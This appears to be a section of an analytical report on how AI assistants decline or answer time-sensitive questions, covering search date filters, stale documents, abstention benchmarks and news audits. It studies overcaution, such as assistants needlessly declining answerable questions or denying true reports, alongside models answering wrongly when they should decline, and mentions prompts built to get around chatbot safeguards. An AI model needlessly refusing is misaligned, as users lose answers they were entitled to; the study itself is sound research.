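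A more reliable approach is to date the event from the text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a filter that removes the search engine's date labels and has a language model judge each result by its content. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit that also judged results by their content, after they had passed through a filter, and found that 137 of 10,000 (1.37 percent) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. The audit did not measure how many usable pages the filter had removed, which is the figure that matters for unhelpful abstention. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, uses a stored set of news articles instead of live search services such as Brave because of problems with their date filters.

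When no page gives the date of an event, an assistant can often still narrow it down. Suppose a news report of 3 May calls A the finance minister of country C, and one of 12 May calls B the finance minister, but neither reports the handover. If both dates are right, the assistant can say that B took office between 3 and 12 May. Saying only "I can't confirm when B took office" would be true, but it would leave out nearly everything the user wanted to know.

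### Ten releases in seven days

The second recurring example, "Which companies released a new model in the last seven days?", shows what an assistant should do with uncertain dates. Suppose it searches and finds ten candidates. Four have dated announcements on the companies' own sites, and each is 99 percent likely to fall within the seven days. Four more appear in this week's news without a release date, and each is 80 percent likely. The last two appear only in an undated round-up, and each is 30 percent likely.

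On average, 4 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.30 = 7.76 of the ten candidates belong in the window. The assistant can list only the candidates that meet a probability threshold. The table shows the result of each threshold and its average points for two values of the wrong-answer penalty *c*, with each item scored separately. Under the rule in the second section, the best threshold is 75 percent for *c* = 3 and 95 percent for *c* = 19.

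| Choice | Items listed | Listed items that are right | True items found | Points if *c* = 3 | Points if *c* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% bar | 4 | 99% | 51% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 75% bar | 8 | 90% | 92% | 4.6 | −8.8 |
| List everything | 10 | 78% | 100% | 1.0 | −34.8 |
| Decline | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Giving some answer is better than declining at both penalties. Even a user who wants near certainty should get the four confirmed releases. An assistant that scored the list as a single answer could still give those four, since the chance that all of them are right is 96 percent if their dates are independent.

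The strict bar protects the user from errors but leaves out about half of the true releases. The assistant doesn't have to choose one bar for everyone, because it can put the items in separate groups:

> "From 29 November to 5 December, companies D, E, F and G released new models, according to dated announcements on their websites. H, I, J and K probably did too, but the news reports I found don't give a release date. I left out L and M because their releases seem to be older. I may also have missed some."

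A journalist can print the first four names and check the next four, while someone who wants an overview can use all eight. An item that is 80 percent likely to be right is worth including under "probably" if a mistake there would do less than four times as much harm as a right item does good. This condition is easier to meet than in a plain list, because the label warns readers and so reduces the harm of a mistake.

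These numbers are right only if the assistant judges its evidence well. If the items it considers 80 percent likely are really 60 percent likely, the list of eight earns only 1.4 points at *c* = 3, and the list of four scores higher. The errors may also be linked. If all four probable items rely on one news site that puts new dates on old stories, all four could be wrong. And the 92 percent in the table covers only the ten candidates, so counting releases that the search missed would lower it.

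More searches can settle many of the uncertain cases. At Anthropic's price of $10 per thousand searches, one more search for each of the six uncertain items would cost six cents, plus the cost of processing the results. If company H's website gives 2 December as the release date, the assistant can move H to the confirmed group.

### When pages disagree

After a search returns several pages, an assistant has to choose which to rely on. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70 percent correctly with search and 49 percent without it.

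To find out why the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed, the researchers gave each one only the pages that contained the answer. If a model then succeeded but failed again when the researchers added back the other search results, they classed the failure as distraction. For both models, reasoning about the pages was a bigger problem than finding them, and distraction was the main cause.

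The researchers then controlled which misleading pages a model saw alongside the right ones. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

| Misleading pages added | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a similar but different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus falsely redated and invented pages | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

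Outdated pages did the least damage, perhaps because models can often discard them by choosing the newest page. That method fails when the newest page answers a different question or when an old page carries a new date. For example, a 2026 article about the artist with the most Album of the Year awards may look like an update to an older page about the record among all winners, including sound engineers. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. The last two rows describe a hostile setting in which a language model invented the pages, so they probably overstate the problem on the ordinary web.

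An old page can do harm even when the model already knows the current answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Models first answered each question without any document. When a model answered correctly, it got the same question again with one outdated document, based on a real official source, in the prompt.

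In one experiment, with about 50 such questions per model, the outdated document alone turned 30 percent of Llama 3.1's right answers and 37 percent of Qwen2.5's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training data, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. These higher figures are less worrying than they look, since a model that follows the document when told to is doing what the user asked.

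The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials, but they had trouble telling when a document had stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues isolated this problem with 50 reversals for which official sources gave the date of the change. They kept the old document and moved only the date of the question from before the change to after it, which had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the prompt stated this in a sentence and in all 50 when it used a table. Smaller models improved less.

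Knowing a page's date helps far less than knowing the dates between which its content was valid. Some databases can supply those dates. Fan and colleagues stored each version of a Chinese law with the dates it was in force, and their search tool returned only the versions that applied at the time of the case. News pages rarely include an end date, because the writer of "A is finance minister" in January does not know that A will leave in May. An assistant has to find the end date by searching for a successor.

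Ranking newer pages higher is a partial remedy. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of answers that were overturned by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when pages had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top.

Outdated facts that a model learned in training can also override newer ones on a page it is given. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a prompt that named a footballer's old club, along with a current page that named the new one, and tracked both names through the models' layers. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. In a separate test, models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the whole question after each page corrected 26 percent of the failures, presumably because the models had lost track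 of the task among the pages they retrieved.

### Answering or declining after a search

Search also changes how often a model declines. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool that covered Wikipedia. Half of the 1,188 questions were answerable. The rest had no known answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

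| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Right abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Search therefore raised scores by 13.3 points on answerable questions and lowered them by 7.0 points on unanswerable ones. Much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The average rate for the other eight models fell only slightly, from about 53 percent to 50 percent, while they still gained about 13 points on answerable questions.

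One explanation for the loss is that the web mostly contains what people know. Few pages state that a question has no answer. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents in the search results for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. Models abstained correctly less than 20 percent of the time when no document gave such a sign and the results seemed to support an answer, compared with about 90 percent of the time or more when all the relevant documents indicated that there was no answer.

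These questions differ from most time-sensitive ones because few of the answerable ones can have depended on recent facts. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered the share of right answers only from 71.4 to 71.1 percent in the six models that took this test. The results are better evidence about questions on the future, such as who will win an election next month, where a search will find polls and predictions but no result.

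Telling models that they may abstain had a larger effect than search did. In the same six models, it raised correct abstentions from 50.2 to 60.2 percent and lowered correct answers from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the instruction helps overall when more than about 13 percent of questions are unanswerable. The share may well be lower for an assistant whose users mostly ask about office-holders, prices and releases, and the instruction would then lose more correct answers than it gained in correct abstentions.

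The reply is hardest to write when a search finds nothing new. Concluding that nothing has happened would be a mistake, as the Maduro denials show, because reports may be only hours old or the query may have missed them. But the lack of a report can be evidence that nothing happened if the source is complete and up to date. El Lahib and colleagues found a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which was good evidence that there had not been one by 2024. If country C's government lists its ministers on a page dated last week and the list still includes A, the assistant can name A and give the page's date. If it finds only articles from January, it should name A, give that date and say that its search found nothing more recent.

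## Benchmarks that score declined answers

An assistant's abstention rate does not show whether it declines too often. A useful test needs a way to identify the questions the assistant should have answered and a rule for how many points a wrong answer loses.

### Five measures

If every question in a test has a label for whether the assistant should answer it, each reply falls into one of four groups.

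| | Assistant answers | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| It should answer | An answer, right or wrong | Needless abstention |
| It should decline | Missed abstention | Correct abstention |

Researchers use these groups to calculate the first four measures below. The fifth also needs a count of right and wrong answers.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Over-abstention rate | Share of the questions it should answer that it declines |
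| Abstention precision | Share of the questions it declines that it should decline |
| Abstention recall | Share of the questions it should decline that it declines |
| Coverage | Share of all questions that it answers |
| Penalised score | Right answers minus *c* times wrong answers |

A useless assistant can score well on any one of the first four measures. One that declines every question has perfect recall, and one that answers every question has full coverage and no over-abstention.

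Researchers can label each question as one to answer or decline for all models, so that every model should decline a question with no known answer. They can also label questions separately for each model, on the principle that a model should answer what it gets right when it tries. *Alignment for Honesty* uses the second approach for its two measures, prudence and over-conservativeness. Time-sensitive questions also need separate labels for each model, because the right label depends on the model's cutoff.

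### Two assistants and 100 questions

Suppose two assistants take a test of 100 answerable questions. The bold assistant gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and declines 15. The cautious assistant gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines 50.

| Assistant | Coverage | Errors among answers | Points if *c* = 0 | Points if *c* = 0.75 | Points if *c* = 1 | Points if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 85% | 29% | 60 | 41.25 | 35 | −15 |
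| Cautious | 50% | 10% | 45 | 41.25 | 40 | 30 |

The cautious assistant gives 15 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the bold assistant, so it scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 15/20, or 0.75, of the credit for a right one. Ranking by accuracy would put the bold assistant first, while ranking by the share of given answers that are wrong would put the cautious one first.

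### The forced-answer test

Neither ranking shows what the cautious assistant could have said about the 50 questions it declined. A forced-answer test asks those questions again and requires a best guess. If the assistant gets *R* of its *D* declined questions right, its abstentions cost it

*R* − *c*(*D* − *R*)

points compared with answering them all. A negative result means that abstaining saved points.

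Suppose the cautious assistant would have answered 30 of the 50 declined questions correctly. Declining them then lowers its score by 30 − 20*c* points, where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. It loses 10 points if the penalty is 1, breaks even at 1.5 and gains 30 points at 3.

Counting its forced answers, the cautious assistant would have 75 right and 25 wrong. That is 15 more right answers than the bold assistant gave, with the same number of errors, so the cautious assistant probably knows more, although its accuracy was lower without them.

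The test labels each question as one the assistant can or cannot answer, and the other measures use these labels. The cautious assistant can answer 75 questions but declines 30 of them, an over-abstention rate of 40 percent. It declines 50 questions in total and is right to decline 20 of them, so its precision is also 40 percent. It declines 20 of the 25 questions it cannot answer, a recall of 80 percent.

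The same total can come from a mix of questions the assistant would probably get right and questions it would probably get wrong. For example, it might have a 90 percent chance of being right on 20 of the declined questions and a 40 percent chance on the other 30, which still gives 30 right answers on average. At a penalty of 3, answering the first group would gain an average of 12 points and answering the second would lose 42. Declining all 50 is therefore better than answering all 50, but answering only the first group is better still. To find such a group, researchers have to collect a confidence score with each forced answer, or ask each question several times and see how often the model is right.

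In the results described earlier, the effect of abstaining on a model's score varied with the model, the questions and the penalty. At a penalty of 1, abstaining raised GPT-5-mini's score on SimpleQA by about 50 points per 100 questions but lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on financial questions about 2026 by about 4. At a penalty of 3, it raised Astra's score by about 88.

The test is more reliable with open questions, which leave less room for lucky guesses than multiple-choice ones. Researchers can also repeat some questions the model had already answered, to see how much a second attempt helps by itself.

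When researchers force a model to answer time-sensitive questions, they should grade each answer twice, once against the current facts and once against the facts at the model's training cutoff. Otherwise they will miss answers that would have been true if the model had given them with a date.

### Evidence that models decline too little

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models abstain too rarely. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets that together mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. The questions to decline fall into six groups: those with no known answer, a false premise, missing context, an unclear intention, a subjective answer, or an answer that may have changed since the model's training.

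The table gives results for eight of the models. Accuracy covers the answerable questions, and both figures are averages over the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |

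Even Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the 20 models at abstaining, gave a definite answer to 29 percent of the questions it should have declined. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its recall was only 2 points higher.

Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention recall. Recall fell by 28 percentage points between Qwen2.5 32B and s1.1, which was built from it, and by 20 points between Llama 3.3 70B and the DeepSeek model built from it, although accuracy rose. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, accuracy on mathematics and science generally improved, but abstention stayed the same or got worse.

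One question asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall but left out the ladder's length. The model s1.1 noted the omission in its written reasoning, then tried several lengths and chose one of the four options. The researchers saw this pattern more widely, with models expressing doubt while reasoning and then giving a definite final answer.

The 24-point drop may not apply to every reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 also reasons before it answers, and its recall was only 3 points below GPT-4o's, though the two models differ in other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The earlier stages raised recall. The last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, reversed only part of that gain, lowering recall from 53 to 51 percent in the smaller model and from 67 to 66 percent in the larger one.

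On most of the datasets, precision was close to 100 percent for most models, meaning that nearly all the questions they declined were ones they should have declined. Recall was low, so they also often answered questions they should have declined. Together, these results are a serious objection to any general claim that language models are too cautious. Making these models readier to answer could easily make them worse.

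### Newer models and the effect of the question mix

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models to abstain. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark on newer open models, including Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3 32B in several trained versions. Without a prompt that encouraged abstention, recall was 39 to 52 percent in the untrained 14B model, its standard reasoning-trained version and four versions of the 32B model. Precision was above 90 percent in all six.

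The old pattern therefore persists in some 2026 research models. They are much smaller than the leading assistants, and several are experimental versions that no company offers to the public, so they are weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The effect of reasoning training was also less uniform than in AbstentionBench. Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised its recall from 39 to 45 percent under an ordinary prompt but lowered it from 60 to 50 percent under a prompt that encouraged abstention. This comparison starts from a base model rather than a finished assistant, which may explain part of the difference.

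High precision should be interpreted carefully because it depends on the share of test questions that a model should decline. The figures for untrained Qwen3-14B imply that this share was about 47 percent and that the model declined only 3.5 percent of the questions it should have answered. Few users ask unanswerable questions that often, so the model's precision would probably be lower in ordinary use.

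Suppose only 50 of 1,000 user questions should be declined, and the model behaves as it did in the test. It would correctly decline 19 of those 50 and needlessly decline 33 of the other 950. The different mix of questions alone would lower its precision from 91 to 37 percent. The prompt that encouraged abstention would add about 10 correct abstentions and 50 needless ones. The over-abstention rate does not depend on this mix, so it is a better guide to how often users will be needlessly refused, provided their answerable questions resemble those in the test.

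### How the labels treat changing facts

AbstentionBench provides much weaker evidence that models abstain too little on changing facts than on other kinds of question. Llama 3.1 8B had an abstention recall of 95 percent on questions about changing facts, compared with 53 percent on false premises and 69 percent on missing context. AbstentionBench describes performance on the changing-facts questions as saturated.

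Their definition of abstention probably contributes to the high score. Like the broad definition in *Know Your Limits*, it includes hedged and partial answers. A smaller language model judges the answers and is instructed to count an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff as an abstention. "As of January 2026 it was A, but this may have changed" therefore gets the same mark as "I can't confirm who the finance minister is."

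The labels cause a second problem. Some of the questions come from FreshQA, a regularly updated question set about current affairs and other changing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues compared FreshQA's answers from 28 October and 18 December 2024. They marked a question as one to decline if its answer had changed between those dates, and as one to answer if it hadn't.

But a model's training data cannot show which facts have changed since its cutoff. Suppose a model is asked who holds each of 100 posts. Its information was correct for all of them at its cutoff, but 17 have since changed hands. Whether it gives a dated answer to every question or replies "I can't confirm that" every time, it will get credit for 17 correct abstentions and be marked down for 83 needless ones.

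The next table compares three policies at a penalty of 3. The strict score depends only on whether the name is right today. The other score gives a true dated answer 0.7 points, as in the earlier example.

| Reply to all 100 questions | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Strict score | Score with credit for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0% | – | 32 | 32 |
| Dated answer | 100% | 17% | 32 | 70 |
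| Abstention | 100% | 17% | 0 | 0 |

Recall and precision cannot distinguish a dated answer, which states when its information was current, from an abstention. A strict score gives a dated answer no more credit than a plain one. Distinguishing all three policies requires a grader that can identify true dated answers.

AbstentionBench also uses the same labels for models with different cutoffs. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a fact changed in early 2024 but not between the two FreshQA versions. AbstentionBench labels the question as answerable, even though the model's information is out of date. If the model declines, the benchmark wrongly counts this as needless abstention.

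Post-training lowered the Tülu models' abstention precision on questions about changing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues interpret this as over-abstention, but the models may equally have learned to add a cutoff disclaimer to answers they still gave.

The judge's instructions count pointing out a mistaken assumption as abstention, so they could reward denial. If a user asks why B replaced A, the judge could accept "B has not replaced A" as an abstention.

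More detailed labels are practical. The researchers classified a sample of 300 replies by hand as full abstentions, partial abstentions or neither to check the judge, which outputs only yes or no. Its output matched the final human labels 88 percent of the time. The judge is also given whether the question should be declined, which might influence its decision. A test of time-sensitive questions could keep the three human categories and add two more, for true dated answers and for denials.

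### SimpleQA and its combined score

SimpleQA avoids these difficulties by excluding facts that change. According to an online summary, *SimpleQA*, two people had to agree independently on each answer. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4 percent of the time. The test's creators estimate that about 3 percent of the questions contain an error.

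A grader classes each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, the combined score is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *r* is the first share and *q* is coverage, this simplifies to

*F* = 2*r*/(1 + *q*).

The bold assistant in the example above would score 65 percent and the cautious one 60 percent. The formula implicitly penalizes errors, because answering one more question raises *F* only if the chance of being right is greater than *F*/2. The cautious assistant would therefore raise its score by guessing whenever it is more than 30 percent sure, which corresponds to a wrong-answer penalty of about 0.43.

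Since *F* cannot exceed 100 percent, the threshold never rises above 50 percent. The score therefore doesn't suit users who lose more from an error than they gain from a right answer, but it is still better than accuracy alone. In the *Nature* comparison of two OpenAI models, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would have the higher combined score, at 23.4 percent to 20.9 percent.

Published comparisons often omit the information needed to judge abstention. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* lists only the share of questions each model answered correctly. For example, it gives 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, 46 percent for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, and 55 percent for GPT-5 with it. A reader cannot tell whether a model with a low figure declined the other questions or got them wrong.

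### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis explicitly penalizes wrong answers in its own benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

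The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and abstentions both earn 0. Since a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, so a model that follows the instructions but takes "confident" to mean 80 percent sure will score lower.

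How partial answers are scored also matters for some time-sensitive questions. When the expected answer is 24.8, for instance, a reply of "25" counts as partly correct. By the same standard, a model that can only put inflation at about 3 percent would get the same score for that answer as for declining.

Artificial Analysis separately reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. The rate is 63 percent for the bold assistant and 9 percent for the cautious one. If the cautious assistant answered everything and got 75 questions right, its rate would be 100 percent, because it would never decline when it did not know.

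A low hallucination rate can therefore come from good judgement or from declining nearly everything. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The main score has a related weakness. When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, only three scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

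No real model came close to doing this. The model that attempted the fewest questions attempted 42 percent of them, and the next lowest attempted 65 percent. On these questions, too, most models erred by answering too often.

### What recent models score

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with version 1.1. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

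Subtracting a model's main score from its accuracy gives the percentage of questions it got wrong. A model with 79 percent accuracy and a main score of 67 got 12 percent wrong, and the remaining 9 percent are abstentions and partly correct answers. The table uses this calculation for results from both versions, including those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
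|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before answering. Between 2025 and 2026, the best score on the original version rose from 5 to 44. Claude's gain came from knowledge rather than caution, since Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus and declined far fewer. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly attributed Claude Fable 5's lead to high accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Fable 5's result partly reflects Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 9 percent of the questions as a fallback.

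Fable 5.2 is still more likely to be wrong than to decline when it does not have the full answer. It answered 12 percent of all questions wrongly, out of the 21 percent it did not get right.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4 percent. Neither was among the top three on the main score, where third place required 64 points. With a 4 percent hallucination rate and a main score of no more than 64, each can have answered at most about 65 percent of the questions correctly. Both must therefore have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions.

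The choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon therefore resembles the choice between the bold and cautious assistants. If Carbon got 65 percent right and 1.4 percent wrong, the best result consistent with its ranking, it would overtake Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 1.3. If it got only 50 percent right, the penalty would have to be about 2.9. Carbon may be declining only what it does not know, or it may be withholding many answers it could have given. AA-Omniscience cannot show which, because it includes no forced-answer test.

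### Readier answers in successive Claude models

Developers also report how abstention changes from one model to the next, often in system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with a model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three sets of factual questions that the model answered without search. Graders classed replies as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main score was correct answers minus incorrect ones, as in AA-Omniscience.

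On one of these sets, 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview got 60.1 percent right and was unsure on 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent wrong. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 33. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the same replies would score −21, which is worse than the zero it would get by declining every question.

Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. Since the net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, Mythos 5.1 must have added slightly more wrong answers than right ones. If the two models otherwise knew the same facts, Mythos 5.1 was right just under half of the time on questions that only Mythos 5 declined. Declining those questions made almost no difference to the net score, but it was better for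 users for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and worse for users for whom it does less.

Claude Opus 5 also became more likely to attempt an answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that its AA-Omniscience score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent. Both can rise because the score counts all the model's correct answers, while the hallucination rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Opus 5 was the better choice at a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, but Opus 4.8 might have been better for a user who would set a higher penalty.

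### Why general scores can miss caution about recent facts

A general score can reveal little about how a model handles time-sensitive questions. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra led the original version of AA-Omniscience with a score of 44, which requires answering at least 44 percent of the questions correctly. It achieved this under instructions to decline unless it was confident. Yet it declined 96 percent of the financial questions about 2026.

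The contrast rules out the simplest explanation, that Astra declines most difficult questions whatever their subject. It does not prove that recency caused the abstentions, because the two tests differ in subject and format as well as date.

A problem with recent facts would barely show in the benchmark's scores. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the original questions concern information that first became available in 2025, so a model that could answer all of those questions but declined them would lose less than 2 points.

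## News audits and the effect of hedged answers on users

News organisations and monitoring companies have tested how chatbots used by the public answer questions about the news, and several counted refusals as well as wrong answers.

### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard is a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sources. For each audit, it picks ten false claims circulating about the news. According to Euronews (2025), it writes three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot receives 30 prompts, and can respond to each by debunking the claim, repeating it, or giving a non-response, such as citing its knowledge cutoff.

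NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot replies repeating a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero. The remaining replies debunked the claim, and their share rose from 51 to 65 percent. A NewsGuard press release (2025) also gives a broader fail rate that includes non-responses. That rate fell from 49 to 35 percent, so whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on whether non-responses count as failures.

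The table adds two audits from the summer of 2025, described in NewsGuard's June report (2025) and its *AI False Claim Monitor* for July (2025). In the last two columns, each debunk scores 1, each non-response scores 0, and each repeated falsehood scores −*c*.

| Audit | Debunked | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Points if *c* = 1 | Points if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 33 | −3 |
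| June 2025 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 32 | −25 |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 55 | 15 |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 30 | −40 |

The chatbots of August 2025 did better than those of August 2024 only if *c*, the harm of repeating a false news story relative to the good of debunking one, is below about 0.8. Repeating a false story probably does more harm than a debunk does good, so the earlier, more cautious chatbots did better by this measure.

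NewsGuard blames a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots stopped declining when they gained web search, and then treated unreliable pages as credible. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) says that over that year developers both made chatbots answer more prompts and gave them access to the web. A chatbot that searches can pick up a falsehood that its training data never contained, even if it declines as often as before. The audits can't separate the effect of web access from the effect of answering more prompts.

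Perplexity's results show that fewer abstentions cannot fully explain the rise in repeated false claims. In August 2024 it debunked every claim, so it had no abstentions that could turn into errors. A year later it repeated false claims almost half the time, as The Decoder reports. That is about 14 of its 30 replies, enough to account for nearly 5 of the 17 percentage points by which the average across chatbots rose. Claude answered every prompt in August 2025, as all the chatbots did, but still avoided a high error rate, repeating only 10 percent of the false claims.

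The choice of claims may matter as much as any change in the chatbots, and two single months are a weak basis for a trend. Between July and August 2025, the share of replies that repeated a falsehood rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as over the whole year. Non-responses fell by 5 points in that month, so that drop can explain at most a third of the rise. The August figures also cover ten chatbots instead of eleven.

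NewsGuard now runs the audit every quarter. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28 percent of replies, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Its public summary omits the non-response rate, so the January figure is weak evidence of whether chatbots had become more cautious again. NewsGuard tested the same eleven products in May 2026 but releases the results only to readers who fill in a form.

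None of these percentages is the error rate for ordinary news questions, because every prompt concerns a false claim. A chatbot that rejected every surprising report would therefore get a perfect score, but it would also reject true reports, as ChatGPT did when it denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro. Including surprising but true reports in the audits would reveal this problem.

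Whether a refusal counts as a failure is also disputable. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises an earlier NewsGuard audit of 570 prompts. Chatbots repeated the false narrative in 152 replies, repeated it with a disclaimer in 29, debunked it in 245 and refused to respond in 144. The failure rate is 32 percent if refusals count as free of misinformation, as they do in that summary, and 57 percent if they count as failures, as in NewsGuard's later fail rate. Neither rule suits every prompt, because declining a neutral question withholds a useful debunk, while declining a malicious request for propaganda may be right.

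### Questions that audiences ask

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions closer to everyday use. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant a selection of 30 real audience questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and told it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 replies.

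Forty-five percent of replies had at least one significant issue. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31 percent of replies, while 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy. Across a larger set of 3,113 questions that included local ones, the assistants refused only 17, or 0.5 percent.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and its own replies from the two rounds allow a rough comparison.

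| BBC replies | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated | 362 | 237 |
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Significant accuracy issue | 31% | 25% |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |

Here refusals and errors fell together, the opposite of NewsGuard's result. The EBU and BBC still cite NewsGuard to support the view that inaccuracy rises when assistants try to answer everything. Their own comparison doesn't support that view, but it is a poor test because the earlier round had only 13 refusals. If all 13 had been inaccurate answers instead, the share of replies with accuracy problems in that round would have risen by less than 3 percentage points. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the rounds, and Google updated the model behind Gemini.

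Outdated answers were among the most common accuracy problems, even though the assistants could consult current pages. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope in at least one reply. Copilot's reply also gave the date of his death. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and missed the one held a month before the question.

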